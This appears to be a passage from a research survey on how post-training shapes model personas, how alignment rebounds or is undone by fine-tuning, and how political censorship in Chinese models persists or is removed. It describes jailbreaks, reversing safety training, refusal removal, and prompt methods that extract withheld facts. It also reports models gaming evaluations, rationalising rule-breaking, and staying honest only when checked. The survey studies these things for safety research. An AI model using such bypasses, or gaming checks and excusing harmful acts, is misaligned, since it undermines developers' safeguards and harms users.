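where v is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the lowest position allowed. If a state's position is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units along the axis. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall benchmark performance. That so simple a push helps so much supports their conclusion that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. They tested no reasoning models and no frontier models, though, and all the users were simulated.

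### From voice to choices

Three studies from the second half of 2026 looked at what characters do as well as how they sound. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed characters from 40 books and scripts in simulated story worlds, with six models playing them from prompts. At 3,846 decisions, it compared the character's action with what the same model did without the persona, given only the character's name, location and factual memories.

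In about three quarters of cases, the model's default already fell within the range that the persona would accept. The persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one case in five. Where persona and default disagreed, the default was usually more cautious. The characters averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 in interviews about their knowledge, relationships and values, but a character's interview score did not predict how far its persona changed its choices. Interviews are therefore a poor test of conduct. These personas were only prompted, and a prompt is weaker than training, so a trained persona might have more influence. The caution shared by so many different characters also fits poorly with the idea that the model is a neutral simulator.

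Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained a disposition into the weights and measured it by choices. Their constitutions described an agent that values an amount of money x at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

For such an agent, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38, so it should choose a certain $40 over the bet, but the bet over a certain $5. Each model's teacher was a copy of that model with the constitution in its prompt. The training situations were open-ended and never used the benchmark's format, which is a menu of options with exact probabilities.

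The character carried over to choices in unfamiliar formats, including one where the model had to act through a tool call. Across four such formats, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models took the risk-averse option 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the benchmark's questions. But those figures come from the best of 12 versions, and direct training did as well or better in the Gemma models.

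Two further results suggest that training drew on a kind of character the models already knew. Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than rules for particular situations in all four models. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion, as though it had learned to act like a cautious person rather than to apply the formula. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which they had not been asked to adopt.

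Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report the least encouraging result in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on constitutions that prohibited harm, dishonesty and gaming evaluations. The constitutions also included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. They trained first on synthetic documents about the rules, then with supervised fine-tuning, and then with reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers followed the constitution. Afterwards, the models almost always chose the preferred cheese and the American company.

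The constitution's values mostly affected the trained models' answers in conversation, and their conduct as agents did not improve to match. In a test of whether an agent will harm the organisation it works for, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third took them about as often. The trained versions gamed the grading less in short written tasks that openly invited it, but about as often as the original on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

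The researchers then used RL to reward the models for breaking the rules by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Over 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent. The character-trained models reached 60 percent in the same 60 steps and roughly caught up by step 120. A version trained without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so that rule can't explain the delay.

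In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", so they had not simply forgotten the rules. The original model reasoned this way in 34 percent of its harmful answers. A persona that can recite its rules while arguing that they don't apply would still pass most tests of tone. Some of the character lasted outside the behaviour that RL rewarded. After separate RL that encouraged cheating on code, the trained models still gamed the short written tasks about half as often as the original. These results come from one 20-billion-parameter model, with a single character-training run per constitution and an artificial reward for harm.

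### When another organisation chose the pretraining text

On the selection view, the pretraining text sets P(c), the probability of each persona before post-training starts. A developer that starts with a third-party base model therefore starts with a distribution that someone else's data produced. If it starts with a finished assistant, as Cursor and Harvey probably did, that distribution also reflects the earlier post-training.

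The starting probability matters less when the new training data is informative. If the saboteur had started at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, three examples of insecure code would raise its probability to 0.61 instead of 0.99, and a fourth would raise it to 0.98. One or two extra examples therefore make up for a hundredfold difference in the starting probability. The same holds for good behaviour, provided that a bad persona would be unlikely to produce the examples.

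The inherited distribution matters most where two personas fit the training examples equally well. An honest persona and one that is honest only when someone might check would give the same answers to most training prompts. If the first is three times as probable as the second in the base model, it will still be three times as probable after a million such examples, because both personas make each example equally likely. To change that ratio, a developer would need examples in which the two behave differently, and it may not know which personas to separate. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text, as Anthropic's researchers recommend, would change the starting odds, but a developer that inherits a pretrained model can do this only by continuing the pretraining.

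Experiments on third-party pretrained models give mixed results. Before character training, the three models that Maiya and colleagues used ranked about 150 traits quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. After all three were trained on the same constitution for a loving persona, the correlation was 0.87, so enough training on a clear character can largely override different starting points, at least in the style a model prefers. Dhoot and colleagues found that the starting model still mattered for risk aversion. Their four models behaved much alike with the constitution in the prompt, but training put the character into the Gemma models far more successfully than into the Qwen ones. How well a model plays a character when prompted is therefore a poor guide to whether training will make that character its default.

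## How easily does the original behaviour return?

A character trained into a model may hold up well in conversation and still be easy to train away. This matters to a developer that inherits a model, because its training could undo the previous developer's safety work, and customers who train the model further could undo the safety work the new developer added.

The original behaviour can return in three ways. A model may produce base-like output without any new training, as Llama-2-7B-Chat did when its answer already contained the first words of a harmful reply. It may lose some of its safety behaviour as a side effect of fine-tuning for a harmless purpose. Or someone may deliberately reverse the alignment, which Qi and colleagues did in only six gradient steps. The first case is the most direct evidence that the old behaviour is still there, because the weights haven't changed since alignment.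 Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model may have learned the behaviour afresh.

### Why the larger dataset might win

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known explanation, which is that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull an aligned model back towards the distribution it learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a language model as a file compressor. The lower a model's loss on some text, the smaller the file it can compress that text into. Pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning then amount to compressing several datasets with one shared code. The code has to fit the mixture, in which each dataset Dᵢ counts in proportion to its size:

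p_mixture = Σᵢ |Dᵢ| pᵢ / Σᵢ |Dᵢ|.

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new fine-tuning data. Write k for |D₁|/|D₂| and l for |D₃|/|D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. For very large k and very small l, the theorem says that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a little new training disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the soft one (alignment) gives far more than the stiff one (pretraining).

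The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent and that the response probabilities in each follow a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve, with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues name this as their main theoretical limitation. They also define γ as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher γ should mean better compression, yet they interpret a rise in γ as a loss. This sign problem affects their claim that the fit gets worse, but not the factor of k.

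A bigger difficulty is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, whereas developers align a model after pretraining it. Suppose refusals have a probability of 0.10 in the pretraining data and 0.98 in the alignment data, and there is a thousand times more pretraining data. Their probability in the mixture is then 0.101. A model that followed this formula would hardly be aligned at all, unless something like the chat template kept the two kinds of text apart. The theorem is therefore more useful as motivation for the experiments than as an account of what happens when one kind of training follows another.

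### Resistance and rebound

Elasticity predicts resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original distribution than back towards it. Rebound means that the more strongly a model has been aligned, the faster it returns towards that distribution when the training is reversed.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on three datasets and saved three checkpoints during training. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were sizeable, such as 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama-2-7B on general instructions, and others were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama-2-13B on safety data. However, the two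 directions use different target texts, and earlier checkpoints may write more predictable text. Training a later checkpoint on earlier responses also moves it back towards a state it has already been in.

The rebound experiments trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during negative training and reached a lower level before the decline levelled off. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama. On film reviews, the pattern persisted when DPO was used for the reversal, and when the negative examples came first.

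The results for model size and pretraining volume fit the theory, but larger models and models pretrained on more data usually need fewer examples to learn anything, so they might have picked up the negative behaviour faster even if they had no earlier behaviour to return to.

### Is dataset size enough?

The theorem describes new fine-tuning data only by its volume. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to individual examples and found that much depends on factors other than volume. They chose three subsets of 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. One contained the examples with the largest gradients, which change the aligned model's weights most. Another contained those with gradients nearest the median, and the third was random.

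| | Aligned model | Median gradients | Random | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks that succeed | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: KL from pretrained / from aligned | | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeed | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: KL from pretrained / from aligned | | 0.68 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.14 |

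The examples with the largest gradients moved both models furthest towards the pretrained distribution, which is consistent with an elastic pull. They were mostly short-answer tasks, where the target is much terser than the aligned model's usual answers. In the last layer, their gradients also pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than those of the median examples did, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41) and the effect was absent in the middle layers.

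Llama became less safe without coming close to a full return to its pretrained state. After the most damaging subset, attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as before, but the model was still much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51).

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give an account of rebound in which the size of the pretraining data doesn't appear at all. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned response. They split the change in S during SFT into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on what the model already predicts. In the simplest case, where training on one situation doesn't affect others, the rebound force is

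−S · Σᵢ aᵢ² + (1 − S) · Σⱼ bⱼ²,

where the aᵢ are the token probabilities when the response will turn out aligned and the bⱼ those when it won't. A sum of squares is large when the probability is concentrated on a few options. Take a model that is aligned 90 percent of the time and spreads its other responses evenly over a hundred options. If it always refuses in the same way, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about −0.90. If it has ten equally likely ways to refuse, the force is about −0.09. By this account, a varied way of refusing should be ten times as stable.

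Huang and colleagues tested whether safety training lasts longer when the refusals are more varied, using base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They trained the models on the same harmful requests with four kinds of refusal: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary written refusals, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on less varied refusals started at the same level of safety but lost it faster during later training, even when that training used only general instructions. All four datasets had the same number of requests, which is evidence against dataset size as the whole explanation. However, stock sentences are much shorter than written refusals, so the less varied datasets also contained fewer tokens, and a defender of elasticity could argue that this difference in size explains the result.

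They also found that a few steps of training on good advice removed most of the broad misalignment caused by training on harmful advice, so bad behaviour can be fragile too. This is consistent with the work of Ji and colleagues, whose own reversed experiment pointed the same way. A pull towards pretrained behaviour would counteract changes in either direction.

Some of Huang and colleagues' measurements are harder to explain by a pull towards pretraining alone. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back at the starting level, and checked how probable the safe answers still were. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the base model. After both stages of training, it was −1.152 if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. With 1,024 steps, a typical token of a safe answer was still about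 40 percent more probable than in the base model, even though the safety rate had returned to its starting level.

### Side effects in models that people publish

Most experiments on side effects use datasets that the researchers chose, which can show how bad the effects get. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings selected by a proximity filter raised the success rate of attacks on audio models from single digits to as much as 87 percent. That result is close to a worst case, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary developers do to a model.

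Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined models that people had published. They collected 2,688 derivatives of four small open models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, and kept about 1,300 whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety. They then picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented ones. The final comparison covered eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B, on 15 benchmarks totalling 12,538 prompts. They scored each model out of 100 for resistance to harmful requests, resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability.

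The Llama models scored on average 4.9 points below the official assistant on safety, 4.8 points below on cyber misuse and 9.5 points below on general ability. The safety average should be read with caution because of the individual results. Negative numbers in the table are improvements, and the last column gives the difference in one set of middle-layer weights.

| Model | Purpose | Safety lost | Cyber lost | Weights differ from Instruct by |
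|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None (the raw base model) | 17.5 | 34.5 | 18.3% |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | 14.2 | 29.9 | 18.3% |
| code-instruct | Writing code | 3.1 | 2.1 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.3% |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | −16.2 | 3.8% |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | 1.9 | −0.7 | 3.4% |
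| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9% |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | −6.2 | −11.6 | 2.4% |

The raw base model never had Meta's safety training, so it had none to lose. The same is probably true of Aegis and code-instruct, since their weights differ from Instruct's by 18.3 percent, just as the base model's do. Excluding these three and the model whose maker set out to remove refusals, the remaining four lost an average of only 0.6 points on safety and improved by 6.8 on cyber misuse. They still lost 9 points of general ability.

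In the Qwen group, average safety rose by 0.7 points, but willingness to answer harmless requests fell by 20.1 points. The clearest harmful side effect occurred in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to solve programming exercises, which lost 13.3 points on safety and 14.9 on cyber misuse even though its weights differed from Instruct's by only 0.2 percent.

Several features of the test make small differences unreliable. Every model received the same system prompt to refuse unsafe requests, so the test could miss losses that appear without such a reminder. This may be why the model with its refusals removed scored only 1.9 points worse than the original. In a scoring check, the three AI judges agreed unanimously on only about 22 percent of answers. Under one safety benchmark's instructions, any answer without a clear refusal also counted as a successful attack. In one example, the judges counted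 a string of punctuation marks this way, so some of the apparent loss of safety may be a loss of coherence.

Ordinary fine-tuning can badly damage safety, but it doesn't always. Developers can't infer the damage from the purpose of the training or how far the weights moved, so they have to measure it.

### An assistant that writes like a base model again

OpenAI released the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 without its base model. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version that behaved much like a base model. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris first tried and failed to get base-like text through prompts alone. He then trained a low-rank update on a sample of ordinary web text.

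According to the model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, which Morris published under the username jxm, the update consists of 60,162,048 numbers, or 0.3 percent of the parameters. When asked for the capital of France, the new model continues with a list of other quiz questions, as a base model might. It also gives instructions that the original would refuse, and in a short test it reproduced three of six book excerpts word for word.

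Morris claims to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its original weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error, because the original base model is not public. The evidence supports part of the claim, because a small sample of web pages couldn't have taught the model most of what it knows about the world and probably didn't contain those three books. The update must therefore have drawn on knowledge the model already had.

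However, a model that retains the original base model's knowledge may not produce the same distribution of text. The update successfully trained the model to write like web pages, but the original base model may have written rather differently, especially if OpenAI had trained it heavily on synthetic data, as some critics quoted by VentureBeat suspected. At about 120 megabytes, the update is also easily large enough to encode a new style.

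The new model sometimes still answers like a polite chatbot when the prompt is laid out as a dialogue. With the original chat template, it can still reason through problems, though less well. Morris may have changed the model's default behaviour rather than removed its alignment.

Repeating the procedure on a model whose base is public would help settle the question, and Morris planned to extend the work to Qwen's assistants. Researchers could then compare the restored model with the true base on kinds of text that were not in the training data, such as code. If the restored model had moved closer to the base on that text too, the training would have recovered something more general than a web-page style.

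### Relearning against learning for the first time

A quick return suggests that the old behaviour had been there all along, but some behaviours are quick to learn from nothing. The control is to run the same training on a matched model that never had the behaviour, and compare the speeds:

R = n_first / n_return.

Here n_return is the number of training steps the aligned model takes to reach a set level of the old behaviour, and n_first is the number the matched model takes. If an aligned model starts giving harmful answers after six steps and the matched model also takes six, R is 1 and the aligned model's speed is no evidence that it had anything hidden. If the matched model takes 600, R is 100, and the aligned model had clearly kept most of what it needed to give those answers.

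Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, has a precise version of this control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) judges unlearning against a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Harmless fine-tuning should not bring the content back in that model, but it often does in an unlearned one. For alignment, the equivalent would be a model pretrained without harmful text. Such a model is expensive to make, and a developer who inherits a pretrained model could not make one at all.

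Even with a matched model, the fine-tuning used as a test may itself introduce the supposedly forgotten knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out this problem and also reports that relearning tends to need fewer examples when their format matches the one used for unlearning. Both models therefore need the same data in the same format.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reduces the problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that nobody could guess from them. When the facts were random birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning, retraining recovered less than 35 percent of the information after two of the unlearning methods, but much more after a third. So training can sometimes remove what earlier training put in, and the original behaviour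 doesn't always return easily.

Huang and colleagues come closest to running the control for alignment. They trained models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its starting value, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round of safety training had lasted, the faster the models became safe again. The same happened with film reviews and with misaligned advice. A better comparison would give the other models an equal amount of neutral training on the same topics, since any training on film reviews might help a model learn a new slant on them faster.

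Alignment that someone has trained away can leave a trace in the model, just as pretraining can leave one after alignment. The reverse case is the worrying one for a developer that inherits a misaligned model. The developer may correct the model and see it pass every behavioural test, yet a few steps of training on bad data could bring the misalignment back.

### What a quick return says about representations

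Ji and colleagues open their paper by saying that current alignment methods "do not truly penetrate the model representations". Their experiments measured losses and outputs, which can't establish that. A high R in the control would show that the aligned model had kept most of the machinery behind the old behaviour, though alignment could still have added something of its own.

Suppose safety training built a detailed new representation of harmful requests and connected it to refusal at a single point. A small update could break that connection, and harmful answers would return at once even though a probe could still read the intact representation. This possibility is more than hypothetical, because Du and colleagues found that Llama refuses along a direction its base model barely used for refusal.

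To distinguish that case from one in which alignment never changed the representations, researchers would have to run the base, aligned and reversed models on the same text and compare the reversed model's internal states with those of the other two. They would need the same check if the original behaviour returned slowly, because a safeguard built to last might only make the weights harder to train, without changing what the model represents.

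## Which ordinary traits of the inherited model survive?

An inherited model has traits that nobody planted as an attack, such as refusing to discuss certain governments or giving way when a user objects. How well such a trait survives a new developer's training depends partly on where it came from. If the first developer added it in post-training, the model may still retain an older behaviour that new training can bring back, but there may be no such behaviour if the trait came from the pretraining text.

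Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models is the best-studied example, because the sensitive topics are well known and researchers can compare these models with ones from other countries.

### Facts the model knows but withholds

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them and DeepSeek about 36 percent, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent. Some answers were false, including one in which a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

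The models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and the rest. If these refusals came mainly from Chinese-language training text, asking in English should have removed most of them. Chinese and other models also behaved more alike on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu therefore suspect that companies restrict their models to comply with Chinese regulation, although an observational comparison can't prove it.

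In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censors. They first discarded any prompt that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, because many requests about China are also harmful. OpenAI's o3-mini-high rejected about 83 percent of the 1,156 such prompts in an earlier public collection.

R1 gave its censored answers without any reasoning. Of these answers, 2.7 percent were outright refusals and the rest were stock positive statements about China, so a developer who counts only refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, censored far fewer of the same prompts. This suggests that R1's own post-training caused much of the censorship, but the comparison is biased in V3's favour because the researchers had kept only prompts that R1 censored.

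R1 can also leave out of its answer something it covered in its reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer.

The best evidence that censored models still know the facts comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who study lying in language models usually have to train a model to lie first, and the result may be unlike anything a company would release, so censored models offer a more natural test. Casademunt's team wrote 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics and used GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, as the source for more than 1,500 facts that good answers would mention. They then tried to get these facts out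 of two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

One of the simplest and most effective methods was to leave out the chat template and give the model a document to continue, in which a "Chinese AI" evades a question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it. Filling the conversation with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions also worked well. Random chat had some of the same effect, so the length of a conversation may itself weaken the censorship.

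Both methods also worked on three much larger models, including Qwen3.5-397B and a newer version of R1. In ordinary chat, all three scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these questions. Either method raised their scores considerably, and they contradicted fewer facts. The weights did not change, so Qwen3.5 must have had the accurate information that it withheld as an assistant.

The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a Qwen3 model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, the model judged the answer almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking for a confession was less reliable, as the smaller Qwen3 model confessed to inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

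Linear probes trained on data unrelated to China could also detect the falsehoods. As in Laubrock's experiments, the models represented the truth without using it in their answers.

The choice of questions somewhat favours that conclusion, because the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered correctly. No prompt can recover a fact that the model never learned. Pan and Xu quote China's internet regulator as reporting in 2025 that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. If companies filter their pretraining data this way, a future base model might never learn facts that today's models know but withhold.

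### A slant that comes with the text

Pretraining can also give a model a political slant without anyone at the company intending it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, and found 3.1 million documents that closely matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64 percent of the total and were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of the material.

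To test what such text does to a model, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text. They trained separate versions on news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. Every version then went through standard post-training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China and compared the answers with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

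After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. If training had no effect, the rate would be 50 percent. The other two collections also raised the rate, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general, but the scripted articles raised it most. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democratic country, whereas after 64,000 random web pages it still called China autocratic.

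The model acquired the slant before ordinary post-training, which did not remove it. A developer who inherits a base model and trains it for an unrelated purpose is in the same situation. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share few tokens with Chinese, so a developer who tests only in English could underestimate the problem. However, Llama 2's original data contained so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could have an unusually large influence. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they could not examine how commercial developers mix their data.

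The experiment shows that a slant from pretraining can survive post-training, but it doesn't show how much slant any recent Chinese release retains from pretraining. To measure that, someone would have to pretrain a matching model on different text, which requires data the companies don't publish.

Choosing an American model doesn't avoid the issue. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese and English answers about equally often. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, the less free the press was, the more favourably four American models tended to describe the government in the local language. This result is a correlation, but it fits the experiment.

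American models also have restrictions. In the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, most of them American. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 percent of those concerning freer countries. The open-weight Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so training on the web does not make this behaviour unavoidable.

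*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that a developer's region affects a model's opinions of political figures, and lists training data, supported languages and moderation policies as possible reasons. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of such a difference comes from the data and how much from company policy.

### Removing the censorship

In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer censored questions. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 prompts in several languages with factual answers, but did not disclose where the answers came from. The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports tests on more than 1,000 examples and says reasoning ability was unaffected.

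*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. The study searched for forbidden topics with a crawler instead of a fixed list of questions. The crawler starts the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and lets the model continue. It then asks for help with each topic the model lists, and starts the next round from the topics the model refuses. On Tülu 3, whose safety data is public, the crawler found about five in six of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse.

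The smaller R1 1776 began as Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which DeepSeek trained further to reason like R1. Perplexity then trained DeepSeek's version to remove the censorship. The crawler found no refusals in the original Llama on 11 groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's version refused in all 11. Perplexity's version refused in 10 of them when its weights were stored in 8-bit form, but in none of those 10 at full precision.

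Storing weights in 8 bits, a form of quantisation, saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. If those values were 0.01 apart and Perplexity's training moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, rounding would return it to 0.50 and erase the change. If much of the new training consisted of changes this small, rounding alone could bring back the older behaviour. Rager and colleagues did not establish that this happened, but a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service had been running the quantised model, which was more censored than the one the company had evaluated. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 2025.

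This result is evidence of lasting censorship only for the 8-bit version, though other work sometimes cites it as evidence that censorship persists in "decensored" models generally. Finding no censorship at full precision doesn't show that it is gone, because the crawler looks for refusals, and most of R1's censorship takes the form of favourable statements.

Training on politics may not be necessary. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen3 models on general examples of honesty that never mentioned the censored topics. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model's answers revealed 26 percent of the facts before this training and 73 percent after it. The training data contained none of those facts, so they must already have been in the model. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also helped, but less.

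A developer who inherits a model may therefore weaken its political censorship without meaning to, just as ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. But the developer cannot count on this, because none of the methods Casademunt and colleagues tried eliminated false answers completely.

### Learning from a censored teacher

A developer can also distil a Chinese model into a different base model. In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT published a test of whether this transfers censorship. Albergotti (2026) first reported the test for Semafor in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, explained the method on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

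CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher to train versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss on financial problems, then asked the teacher and its students 152 matched pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. For example, a question about the Great Leap Forward was paired with one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. The second question helps distinguish a model that avoids all painful history from one that protects the Chinese government.

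Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human ratings (r = 0.948). On the core political pairs, the teacher's answers to the Chinese and non-Chinese questions differed by 45.45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the model it started from.

This is a useful result about a common way of using distillation, but the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. A critic in the same discussion quoted CTGT's count of 220 training prompts, 176 examples from the student's own attempts and 181 SFT answers. The training therefore included no examples of DeepSeek evading a political question, and little of its writing on anything else. The headline about undoing censorship is misleading, since gpt-oss had no Chinese censorship to undo.

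The study covers a single teacher and student family. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has an interest in reassuring buyers about distillation, though Albergotti notes that the models it ships to customers do not use Chinese models.

Distillation can pass censorship to an American base model when the teacher's data includes it. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B refuses political topics that the original Llama would discuss. Casademunt and colleagues report that it still tells far fewer falsehoods than R1, possibly because Llama was uncensored before distillation. What a model picks up from its teacher seems to depend on the topics in the teacher's data and on what the model had already learned.

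### Why shared starting weights matter

CTGT's experiment was worth running because a trait can sometimes pass between models through apparently unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, even after the researchers filtered out any references to the trait. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same starting model.

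A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For some prompt, let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

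η Jᵀ J Δ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

Δᵀ(η Jᵀ J Δ) = η ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. For a network with two weights, take Δ = (1, 1) and J = (3, −1). The student moves in proportion to (6, −2). Its second weight goes the wrong way, but overall it still moves towards the teacher, with an overlap of 4η.

The prompt doesn't have to be about the trait. Training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers can pull its weights towards the teacher's, and the student may pick up the trait as a result. When the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to each weight, and the calculation no longer guarantees any overlap between the student's weight changes and the teacher's. The calculation also covers only a small step from a shared start, so it doesn't predict how much of a trait will transfer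 in practice.

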